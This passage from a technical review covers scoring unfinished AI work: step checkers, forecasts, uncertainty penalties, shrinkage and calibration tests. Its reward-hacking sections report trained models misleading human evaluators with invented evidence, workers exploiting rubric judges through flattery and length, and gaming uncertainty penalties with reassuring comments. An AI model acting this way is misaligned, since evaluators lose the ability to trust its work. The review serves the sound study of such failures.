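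The team addressed this with a consensus filter, which kept a solution for training only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step or agreed that there was none. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on them found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's verdicts, but its choice of finished answers barely changed.

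When the team applied the filter to a larger dataset, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5. It chose the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, finally beating the majority vote, though by only 1.4 points. A good step checker can therefore help choose answers.

This filter, like the agreement filter in *Athena*, suits a step checker better than a forecaster because it discards solutions with mistakes that the worker usually fixes.

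*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) suggests that extensive step labelling is still valuable. In its comparison on *ProcessBench*, a model the Qwen team trained with large-scale step labels had the best overall result, while a model trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" had a very low F1.

### Early polish and necessary detours

Even a perfectly accurate score for current quality can lead to a bad decision. An evaluator that kept only the attempt with the highest current quality would keep A and discard B and C, each more than twice as likely to succeed. B earns no credit under the list of requirements for finding the source of the fault, which may have been the hardest part of the job.

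A step checker might do better if it recognised A's design as an error. But if every edit is correct for the cases it covers, the checker may have nothing to flag until the worker reaches the hard cases.

Model judges can make this worse by treating neat presentation as quality. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed programs without affecting what they do, for example by lengthening variable names or describing the code as correct in a comment. Both changes typically made judges accept wrong code more often. All the judges tested were susceptible, in all five programming languages, and instructions meant to reduce the bias did not remove it. An early attempt with tidy names and confident comments could therefore score well above an untidy one with a better idea. Evaluators can check for this as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) does, by keeping the code fixed and varying only the cues around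 it. A systematic change in the verdict then points to the presentation as the cause.

Some good work also has to get worse before it gets better. Suppose the rewrite in attempt C began by removing an old module, which cut the share of requirements met from 0.40 to 0.30. A score based on current quality would fall, even if the rewrite can't succeed without removing the module.

First-error detection is harsher still, because once a worker tries an idea that fails, the prefix stays wrong for the rest of the work, even if the worker notices the failure and abandons the idea. One proof in *LeanPRM* begins "as a first attempt" with the number 1, where the task requires a number larger than any given bound. In a later step, the worker concedes that 1 is too small but tries to prove the bound anyway, and the system marks that step and the next as incorrect. Those marks are defensible, but the evaluator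 creates a problem if it then holds the failed attempt against everything that follows, including a correct second attempt.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, keep labelling steps after the first mistake. Their method distinguishes error propagation, in which later steps build on the mistake, from error cessation, in which the worker corrects it and the reasoning becomes sound again. They used a model judge to label 1.7 million samples this way. This is harder than labelling under the first-error rule, because it requires determining whether each later step still depends on the mistake.

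*VersaPRM* (2025) relaxes the standard for the step itself. Under its instructions, a good step may correct an earlier mistake or turn out to head in the wrong direction, as long as its statements are accurate and its approach is logical. A step with a false statement doesn't qualify, even if the statement happens to help. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that a step may be useful without being correct, since a worker may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover the answer.

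### Workers that learn to look right

So far we have assumed that the worker ignores the score. If training rewards the worker for apparent quality, it may learn to improve how the work looks more than the work itself. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually by using an automatic stand-in for their judgement. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves. Evaluators then had ten minutes to judge each program, or three minutes to judge an answer about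 a long story.

After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although correctness barely improved. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, rose by 18.3 points for programs and by 24.1 points, to 65.1 percent, for one version of the story task. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

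The experiment is now contested. A 2026 critique from ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When the critics reran one version of the story task with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

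The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task with fixes. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but may still be informative about evaluators that cannot check the work. An evaluator judging unfinished work can be in much the same position, because the tests that would show how good it is may not be able to run yet.

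A similar pattern appears in newer experiments with model judges and rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a worker every 20 training steps with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from a different model family. The training judge's score kept rising, while the stronger judge's score rose and then fell. If the training judge were merely too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would still have moved together.

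A better judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge that wrongly credits a criterion from a rubric that leaves something out. A worker can satisfy every listed criterion while its answers become less accurate, less relevant or more long-winded. In this study, trained workers beat their starting versions when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it, winning at most 37.6 percent of those comparisons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the common ways to exploit such judges, and adds biases to a judge to study how workers come to exploit them.

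Step-correctness labels do not prevent reward hacking either. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a scoring model on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it as the reward for mathematical reasoning. With one 7-billion-parameter worker, training collapsed into reward hacking in fewer than 50 rounds. A scoring model that learned from a language model's own probabilities, with no human labels, did not collapse this way at any point in training with the same worker, but a different worker eventually exploited it too.

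## Lowering a score for uncertainty

Rollout counts, learned forecasts and rubric scores can all be wrong, and an evaluator often has some idea how far to trust them. In the running example, subtracting one standard deviation from each mean forecast moved attempt C from first place to second, behind B. Whether this adjustment is sensible depends on what the evaluator is uncertain about.

### Chance and ignorance

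Suppose one repair relies on an unreliable server, and half of several thousand rollouts have passed the tests. Another repair calls an undocumented function that either always works or never does, and the evaluator thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Both repairs should get a forecast of 0.50. The uncertainty about the first comes from chance in how the work will turn out (aleatoric uncertainty), while the uncertainty about the second comes from the evaluator not knowing the true odds (epistemic uncertainty). A single rollout would show whether the function works, but another thousand rollouts of the server repair would leave its forecast near 0.50.

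For a pass-or-fail result, the two add up neatly. If q is the true probability of success and p is the evaluator's average estimate of it, the variance of the result is:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

E[q(1 − q)] is the part of the variance due to chance, and Var(q) is the part due to ignorance. If the four estimates for attempt C are equally likely to be right, 0.1475 of its 0.1875 variance comes from chance and 0.04 from ignorance. B's variance is 0.21, of which only 0.0025 comes from ignorance. B's result is therefore slightly harder to predict than C's, even though the evaluators know B's odds much better.

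Because expected final value already allows for chance, subtracting the standard deviation of the result, √(p(1 − p)), counts the same failures twice, with strange effects:

| Chance of success, p | Standard deviation of the result | p minus the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 (attempt B) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 (attempt C) | 0.43 | 0.32 |

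Work with no chance of success scores the same as work with a 50 percent chance, and work with a 10 percent chance scores below both. The score falls as the chance of success rises from zero to about 15 percent, so within that range a worker would lose reward by improving its chances. A smaller penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, work with no chance of success ties with work that has a 20 percent chance. The penalty also leaves C ahead of B, because it does not account for how much the evaluators disagree.

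An evaluator may have good reason to dislike failure, for example if a bad repair would take down a live system. The outcome reward can reflect this directly by giving a harmful failure −1 instead of 0. The expected value then accounts for the harm without penalising unpredictability for its own sake.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that even when uncertain scores are right on average, an evaluator who picks the highest-scoring option should expect it to turn out worse than its score.

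Let w be the attempt with the highest score and t the attempt with the highest true value. The score of w is at least as high as the score of t, which equals t's true value on average because the scores are unbiased. The true value of t is at least as high as the true value of w. So, on average, the winning score is at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is strictly higher if errors sometimes change which attempt wins.

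In an example from Smith and Winkler, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Scores based on rollouts are inflated in the same way. If eight attempts each have an even chance of success and the evaluator runs eight rollouts of each, the highest score will be about 0.75 on average.

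The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper replaced some simulated figures that came from a faulty model, but this pattern remained.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the size of the overestimate when an evaluator picks the best of N items with normally distributed scores:

average overestimate = √(v(1 − b)) × m_N

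Here v is the variance of the scoring errors, and b is the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The last term, m_N, is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and b is 0.5, the winner of ten attempts is overrated by about 0.11 and the winner of a hundred by about 0.18. Generating more attempts therefore makes the winning score overstate the winner's quality by more, even if the winner is better.

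*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction to a score depends on whether the evaluator is picking the best option or estimating what the chosen option is worth. If every attempt's score is equally reliable, lowering the winner's score gives a better estimate of its value but doesn't change which attempt wins. Correcting the scores can change the choice when some are more reliable than others.

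### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, the value the evaluator would have expected before looking at the attempt. They call this "disciplined skepticism". In its simplest form:

adjusted score = prior + b × (score − prior)

Suppose the prior is 0.50. A score of 0.90 with reliability 0.5 becomes 0.70, and a score of 0.80 with reliability 0.9 becomes 0.77. The order reverses even though the calculation includes no penalty for risk. An evaluator who cares only about the average number of successes should prefer the attempt that scored 0.80, because less of its score is likely to be noise.

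In the running example, C stays ahead of B unless its score is less than four-fifths as reliable as B's. C's score may well be that unreliable, given how much the evaluators disagree about it, but their disagreement alone isn't enough to show this.

The earlier rollout estimates based on every success rate being equally plausible beforehand also use shrinkage. After K successes in N rollouts, the estimate is (K + 1)/(N + 2), which moves K/N towards 0.50 with a reliability of N/(N + 2).

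*SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to a search for better prompts, the instructions given to a language model. Its method keeps whichever changes score best. Chaining the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4 percent, which the paper treats as inflated by selection. The average change improved performance by an estimated 1.02 percent, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 percent. But the average standard error of a measurement was 3.05 percent, so most of the variation in measured gains was noise. With the usual formula for normal errors, the reliability of a typical measurement is 1.88²/(1.88² + 3.05²), or about 0.28. An observed gain of 5 percent would shrink toward the average, to about 2.1 percent.

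How well shrinkage works depends on how good the prior is. If this worker usually completes 20 percent of such repairs, 0.20 is a better prior than 0.50, and the scores of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.55 and 0.74. A prior of 0.50 also raises low scores. An attempt that scores 0.10 with reliability 0.5 moves up to 0.30, which may keep a hopeless attempt going.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations that ordinary shrinkage got worse as the true average moved away from the assumed one. Its hybrid estimator did better than unadjusted scores across the range tested, though ordinary shrinkage did even better when the assumed average was close to the true one. An evaluator with records of finished work can use them to estimate the prior. A score that is already the average supported by all the available evidence needs no further shrinkage, even after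 selection.

### Lower bounds and what they guarantee

A lower bound is a score minus a multiple of the spread among several evaluators' scores, as in the opening table. Unlike shrinkage, this adjustment never raises a score, and the result is deliberately lower than the best estimate.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. They derive all three from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest plausible scores but pays a cost for departing from what the evaluators believe. The resulting score is:

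cautious score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is a score drawn from the evaluators' estimates, and β sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for shifting the weights. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

For attempt C, the mean estimate is 0.75 and the lowest is 0.55. With β at 0.05, the full formula gives 0.58, but the version that subtracts the variance gives 0.75 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.35, which is lower than any evaluator's estimate. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance version can do this. For B, whose estimates are close together, both versions give about 0.68.

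A handful of evaluators also gives a poor estimate of the spread. With five evaluators and normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of the variance at about 71 percent. The same formula gives about 82 percent with four. In practice, the standard deviations in the running example would therefore be rough guesses, and lowering scores by a large multiple of them can decide the ranking.

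The theoretical case for lower bounds comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. There the approach is called pessimism. A simplified version of the proof concerns a single choice. Suppose the evaluator knows a margin Γ for each attempt, such that the true value is certain to lie within Γ of the score. If it picks the attempt with the highest score minus Γ, then:

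true value of the choice ≥ true value of the best attempt − 2Γ(best)

This holds because the chosen attempt's true value is at least its lower bound. The evaluator chose the attempt with the highest lower bound, so that bound is at least the best attempt's lower bound, which is at most 2Γ(best) below the best attempt's true value. The most the evaluator can lose therefore depends only on its uncertainty about the best attempt. Picking the highest raw score gives a weaker guarantee, because the loss can also grow with the evaluator's uncertainty about the attempt it picked.

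Jin and colleagues (2021), whom Hahami and colleagues cite as a source of the idea, extended this to decisions with many steps. They showed that the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. The past record must therefore cover what a good policy does, but it needn't cover everything a bad policy might do. The margins must also hold for every relevant state and action at once, at least with high probability.

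These conditions narrow the guarantee. Suppose B is certain to lie between 0.65 and 0.75, and C between 0.55 and 0.95. An evaluator who compares lower bounds chooses B. If B is the best attempt, the evaluator loses nothing. If C is the best, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.40, and the real loss could reach 0.30. Choosing C for its higher mean could lose at most 0.20. So pessimism guarantees a result close to the best attempt only if the evaluator knows that attempt's value well, and it may lead the evaluator to reject a better attempt whose value is less certain.

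The standard deviation of four opinions is also not a guaranteed margin of error, since all four evaluators may be wrong in the same direction. An evaluator who can run more rollouts of C may do better to investigate C than to reject it.

### Learning how far to trust a score

Li and colleagues train a single model, BetaPRM, to output a forecast together with its reliability. They represent the possible success rates of an unfinished state by a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration κ, which is larger when the possible rates lie closer together. Its standard deviation is:

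σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

The spread among evaluators in the running example corresponds to a κ of about 83 for B and 3.7 for C.

The training data contain about 3.2 million steps from solutions to questions with images, with 16 rollouts for each step. An ordinary model would learn to predict K/N, the fraction of rollouts that succeed. BetaPRM learns a distribution that makes the observed count K likely, so training penalizes it heavily for a concentrated forecast in the wrong place and less for a spread-out one. An extra term discourages high concentration when the forecast's mean doesn't match the count.

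When choosing among 16 finished solutions, BetaPRM beat an ordinary scoring model by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying language model. It lowered a solution's score for each step whose σ exceeded a threshold. The team selected the threshold and the size of the penalty from 15 combinations. The ordinary model had no such settings, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

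Another of their experiments is relevant to the difference between chance and ignorance. They used scores to decide whether to stop sampling solutions and, if not, which unfinished solution to continue from. They compared the learned σ with √(μ(1 − μ)), the penalty that counts chance twice, and with no penalty. Across two language models and four sets of problems, average accuracy was 38.2 percent with the learned σ, 36.2 percent with the double-counting penalty and 34.8 percent with no penalty. The learned σ gave the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of model and problem set.

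The double-counting penalty still beat no penalty in seven of the eight settings, which seems to weaken the argument against it. But it also led to more text in every setting, so the extra computation may explain the improvement. The learned σ was more accurate than the double-counting penalty while using fewer tokens in seven settings and slightly more in one. This is fairly good evidence that the learned reliability helps, although the versions without it also used a different scoring model.

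### Errors from the wrong finisher

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate a scoring model's own error from the mismatch between finishers:

score − true value for this worker = (score − true value for the training finisher) + (true value for the training finisher − true value for this worker)

In the earlier example, attempt A had a success rate of 90 percent with the strong finisher and 30 percent with the original worker. If a model trained on the strong finisher's rollouts scores A at 0.85, its total error relative to the original worker's rate is 0.55. The model's own error contributes −0.05, and the difference between the finishers contributes 0.60. More data from the strong finisher could remove only the model's own error.

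Their method, BayesianPRM, has 20 small scoring heads on top of one shared language model. A separate network, trained on held-out data, learns to weight the heads by their reliability for a given state. The method then shifts weight toward lower-scoring heads by multiplying each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, and rescaling. If four heads with equal initial weights gave the four estimates for C, the combined score would be 0.55, almost exactly the lowest estimate. For B, it would be 0.66.

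With an 8-billion-parameter worker, BayesianPRM's forecasts were closer to the success rates in fresh rollouts than an ordinary scoring model's, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.173 compared with 0.209. BetaPRM did worse than the ordinary model, at 0.225, so learning to report reliability evidently doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

The gains in choosing answers were smaller. The solution that BayesianPRM scored highest out of 16 was correct 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.0 percent for the ordinary model, 55.7 for BetaPRM and 55.4 for a plain average of the heads. Leaving out the shift towards lower scores reduced BayesianPRM's accuracy to 55.7 percent. Making the shift much stronger or somewhat weaker also reduced average accuracy, though the weakest shift worked best on one of the four sets of problems. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a correction that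 only lowers scores is mainly suited to scores that are too high.

The correction is also weak because its formula can lower a score only when the heads disagree. If all 20 heads learned from the strong finisher and agree that A is worth 0.85, the score stays at 0.85, however badly the original worker would do.

### Penalties during training

BetaPRM and BayesianPRM only choose among solutions. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a penalty for uncertainty to train a worker, though they scored finished replies, not partial ones. Their reward model, PURM, learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, and it gives each reply a mean reward and a standard deviation. PURM measures a reply's uncertainty as the average overlap between that reply's range of possible rewards and the ranges of other replies. The worker receives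 the mean minus λ times this overlap.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter worker and had another model compare its replies with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the worker's win rate peaked at 49.1 percent after 640 steps and then declined. With PURM and a λ of 10, it peaked at 54.7 percent after 960 steps. With a λ of 0, the worker performed about as well as it did with the ordinary model. With a λ of 50, it stopped exploring and failed to learn a stable strategy.

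An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did less well. Its win rate peaked at 47.0 percent using the mean score, 47.8 percent using the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and 50.3 percent using the lowest score. Both cautious methods did better than the mean, but the usual variance penalty still did worse than a single ordinary model.

It is hard to tell how much of PURM's success comes from penalising ignorance. When the team reversed some of the human preferences in the training data, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. Its uncertainty therefore reflects inconsistent labels, a form of chance, as well as unfamiliar material. The overlap also gets smaller when a reply's mean reward is far from those of other replies, so an unusually good reply can receive a smaller penalty even if its reward is no more certain. Using the standard deviation instead as the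 penalty gave worse results.

### When penalties backfire

An evaluator that lowers scores for uncertainty will mark down some work only because it is unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues count it as a success that PURM's uncertainty was higher for mathematics, legal questions and replies in Chinese or Japanese than for ordinary chat. Higher uncertainty is right for a model trained mostly on other material, but if it becomes a penalty, a correct legal answer loses reward because of its subject.

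Attempt C has the same problem. Few workers have tried a rewrite like it, so evaluators may disagree about it. If the mean forecasts are right, choosing attempts like B over attempts like C results in five fewer successes per hundred attempts. The loss may persist, because an evaluator that always rejects such rewrites never sees how they turn out.

When evaluators share an error, their scores agree and the penalty for uncertainty is too small. This can happen when every scoring head has learned from the same strong finisher. Sun and colleagues found that their five-model ensemble was about as certain on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. The models had learned from the same preference data, which may have led them to make similar mistakes.

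Adding more judges of the same kind does little to reduce bias. Arbuzov calculates that k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ remove bias about as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Yet averaging their scores reduces random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks far more precise while remaining almost as biased. Adding judges with different training data or methods would help more than adding similar ones.

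A worker that receives the penalised score as its reward also has a reason to look predictable. Suppose it replaces C's ambitious design with a conventional one that everyone agrees has a 60 percent chance of success, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true forecast falls from 0.75 to 0.60, but the penalised score rises from 0.55 to 0.58, so the worker gets a higher reward for a design that is less likely to succeed.

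It could also leave the code alone and add reassuring comments. If the comments brought all four evaluators' forecasts to 0.75, the penalised score would rise by 0.20 with no change in the chance of success. A test equally likely to show that C's true chance was 0.95 or 0.55 could raise the score by the same amount on average, because it would remove the disagreement while leaving the average forecast at 0.75. The penalised score therefore gives uninformative comments the same credit as a useful test.

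Sun and colleagues intend their penalty to keep the worker's replies similar to those the reward model was trained on. The worker improved for longer in their experiment, which suggests that the penalty can limit reward hacking. They did not measure whether the replies also became more conventional, or whether the worker learned to write weak replies to which the reward model assigns low uncertainty.

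## Checking scores against finished work

To decide whether to lower, raise or keep an evaluator's scores, an engineer can measure how wrong they tend to be by letting scored work finish. The engineer takes a few hundred tasks that weren't used to build the evaluator, has the intended worker attempt them, and saves the evaluator's scores at fixed points, say after steps 10, 20 and 40. Every run continues to the end, even if it looks hopeless, and the engineer then compares the saved scores with the results.

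One finished run is weak evidence of whether a score was accurate. Yao and colleagues point out that the run is a single draw from the state's chance of success, so a pass does not show that a forecast of 0.30 was wrong. To check the scores, the engineer has to pool many runs or run several rollouts from each saved state. Scores saved from the same run share its outcome, so 200 runs give 200 outcomes even if the engineer saves ten scores from each.

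Tasks used to tune the evaluator should not reappear in the test. Yao and colleagues tuned the weights of their scoring criteria on some pairs of runs and tested them on other pairs, but the same runs appeared in both sets. The tuned scores ranked the better run first in 72.9 percent of the test pairs, and would probably do so less often on new runs.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

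Brier score = average of (score − result)²

A lower Brier score is better, but even a perfect forecast doesn't score zero when the outcome is uncertain. If attempt B's true chance of passing is 0.70 and the evaluator reports 0.70, the squared difference is 0.09 when B passes and 0.49 when it fails, for an average of 0.21. Reporting 0.90 would raise the average to 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is the square of the evaluator's error. If the engineer compares the forecast with the success rate in eight rollouts instead of a single result, the part due to luck falls from 0.21 to about 0.03. Brier scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same kind of result.

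**Expected calibration error** measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The engineer groups states with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 states score about 0.70 but only 55 succeed, and 300 states score about 0.30 and 81 succeed. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.03, and the calibration error is 0.06. A group scoring near 0.70 needs roughly 90 independent runs before a gap of 0.10 is twice its standard error.

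An evaluator can have no calibration error and still be useless. If states like A, B and C are equally common, then 58.3 percent of attempts succeed, and an evaluator that gives every attempt 0.583 is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.243, compared with 0.203 for an evaluator that reports the true chances. It makes sense to report both calibration error and the Brier score, with the Brier score of a constant forecast as a baseline.

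### Early, middle and late states

Errors at different stages can cancel out. Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 0.60 to equal numbers of early and late states, and 70 percent of the early states and 50 percent of the late states succeed. Overall, 60 percent succeed, so the pooled calibration error is zero even though the scores are off by 0.10 at each stage.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of four models at checkpoints in real agent runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Any evaluator of long runs should have to beat that baseline too.

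An evaluator that scores finished work well may still score unfinished work badly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested a reward model trained only on complete responses. The model identified the response people preferred 92.6 percent of the time when it saw both in full, but only 51.1 percent of the time when it saw the first half of each. Training the model so that its score at each point predicted both its next score and its final score raised its accuracy on the first halves to 84.7 percent and barely changed its accuracy on full responses.

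The engineer should define the stages by steps or tokens used, because nobody knows during a run when it will be half finished. The set of runs still going also changes from one stage to the next. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, all eight attempts were unfinished after 20 steps on 453 of 500 tasks, but after 80 steps on only 110. The attempts their method chose solved 62.9 percent of the 453 tasks and 45.5 percent of the 110. Much of that drop could be because harder tasks take longer.

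### The no-drift test

An exact forecast has no predictable drift under a fixed policy, which gives the engineer a second test:

E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] = V(s_t)

The score of unfinished work should equal the average score expected at the next step. A sequence of scores with this property is called a martingale. If a draft scores 0.60 but the versions that could follow it average 0.70, the first score was too low, assuming the later scores are right. Checking the later scores against finished work can show whether they are.

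To run the test, the engineer takes all the states that scored about 0.60, averages their scores at the next checkpoint, and repeats this for other starting scores. An average over all states could miss a tendency for low scores to rise and high scores to fall. Regressing the change in score on the present score can detect this tendency, because the slope should be zero.

Drift also gives a clue to what a judge is reporting, whatever its instructions say:

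| What the score reports | Usual drift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final value | None | The forecast already allows for later steps |
| Current quality | Up | The work becomes more complete |
| Forecast with an uncertainty penalty | Up | The evaluator learns more, so the penalty shrinks |
| Chance of no error so far | Down | Every step adds another chance of error |

An upward drift in scores doesn't prove that the evaluator is penalising uncertainty, because a forecaster that is too pessimistic early on also drifts up. A further check is to give the evaluator more information about a saved state without letting the worker continue. On average, a score lowered for uncertainty should rise as the uncertainty falls, while a sound forecast should stay the same.

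### How the test can mislead

Dropping weak runs makes the average score appear to drift when it hasn't. Suppose some runs score 0.60 and are equally likely to move to 0.80 or 0.40. If the engineer stops every run that falls to 0.40, the remaining runs average 0.80, and the original score looks too low. Leaving out finished runs also distorts the average. Suppose 100 runs score 0.60, and by the next checkpoint 50 have finished, 40 of them successfully, while the other 50 now score 0.40. Counting the finished runs as 1 or 0 gives an average of 0.60, but leaving them out gives 0.40. Changing the worker partway through also makes the test invalid, because the first score was a forecast of the original worker's result.

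Sorting runs by how they ended can also mislead evaluators. Nikulkov found that early scores were too low for the responses people preferred and too high for the ones they rejected. Even the best possible forecasts would show this pattern, because every successful run that once scored 0.70 must later rise to 1. A more informative check is whether the current score predicts the change from the current score to the final score. It should not, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation, which suggests that high scores should have been higher and low scores lower.

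A constant score passes the no-drift test at every step before the result arrives. If it equals the overall success rate, it passes at the end too. The test therefore can't replace the Brier score.

### Martingale tests of model judgements

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the regression to language models' judgements about future events, disputed opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first model believed its answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. For disputed opinions, the average slope was 0.103 per reasoning step. At that rate, the gap between a belief of 0.90 and a belief of 0.10 would widen by about 0.08 in one step.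 Larger violations went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions, but the team did not establish this link for paper reviews.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite in newer models, which overreacted to new results when they chose experiments and received real data after each round. The team also found a flaw in the test. When readings of a belief are noisy, an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, even if the belief hasn't changed. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent had a slope of −0.035 instead of zero. The correction divides the covariance between the latest change and the previous reading by the covariance between the present and previous readings. With this correction, the simulated agent's slope was 0.002, which was not distinguishable from zero, but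 the real models still appeared to overreact.

This noise lowers slopes, so the positive slopes that He and colleagues found may be underestimates. The effect is larger for scores based on a few rollouts. For example, if true success rates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.22, scores from eight rollouts will have a slope of about −0.34 even if the true values don't drift.

Whether to correct for the noise depends on what the engineer is testing. Akke and colleagues were studying beliefs they could measure only imperfectly, so they were right to remove the noise. But if the noisy score itself will guide decisions, its tendency to fall after a high reading is a real defect, and the remedy is to shrink the score towards a prior.

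### How far process reward models overstated success

*Know What You Don't Know* compared scores with finished work for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem and then completed eight rollouts from each unfinished state. The main scoring model was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

On 500 mathematics problems similar to the scoring model's training data, the calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the worker. On 60 harder competition problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Nearly all of this error came from scores that were too high. For the worker with the largest error, such scores contributed 0.402 of the 0.414 Brier score.

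One reason the scoring model tended to overstate success is that it had no information about which worker would finish the solution. Another may be that the Qwen team trained it to check steps rather than forecast success. But the *Math-Shepherd* scoring model, which was trained on rollouts, also tended to overstate success, so the Qwen team's choice of training can't be the whole explanation.

Common corrections apply the same curve to every score, for instance by lowering every 0.90 to 0.60. They can't distinguish an easy problem from a hard one with the same score. The researchers instead used quantile regression, retraining a small part of the scoring model to give low, middle and high estimates of the success rate. For a success rate p, an estimate r and a chosen quantile β, the training loss is:

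loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 for overestimating by 0.10 and 0.01 for underestimating by 0.10. The model therefore learns an estimate that the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten. With β at 0.5, it learns the median, which the researchers used as the corrected score. The median can differ from the mean. If 60 percent of similar-looking states never succeed and the rest succeed 90 percent of the time, the median success rate is 0 and the mean is 0.36.

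After the correction, the calibration error on the competition problems was between 0.004 and 0.098. The lowest figure came from a worker that solved only 0.4 percent of the problems, so a constant score of zero would have done about as well. When every group of scores was given equal weight, the error still ranged from 0.13 to 0.40, which suggests that some of the less common scores remained far from the actual success rates.

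### Deciding how many attempts to make

Ranking needs only the right order, but budgeting needs the actual probabilities. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

If each attempt to finish from a state has a 0.30 chance of success, 13 independent attempts are needed for a 99 percent chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.70, 4 are needed. Squaring both scores would leave their order unchanged but raise the calculated number of attempts to 49 and 7. Scores that are too high lead to too few attempts. If the evaluator gives 0.60 to a state whose true value is 0.30, the calculation gives 6 attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls to 88 percent. Even when an attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise it.

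*Know What You Don't Know* used this formula to choose how many attempts to allow per problem, from 1 to 64, with a target of 99 percent and the cautious estimate at β = 0.1. For three of the workers, the table gives the percentage of the 500 problems each solved, with the average number of attempts in brackets.
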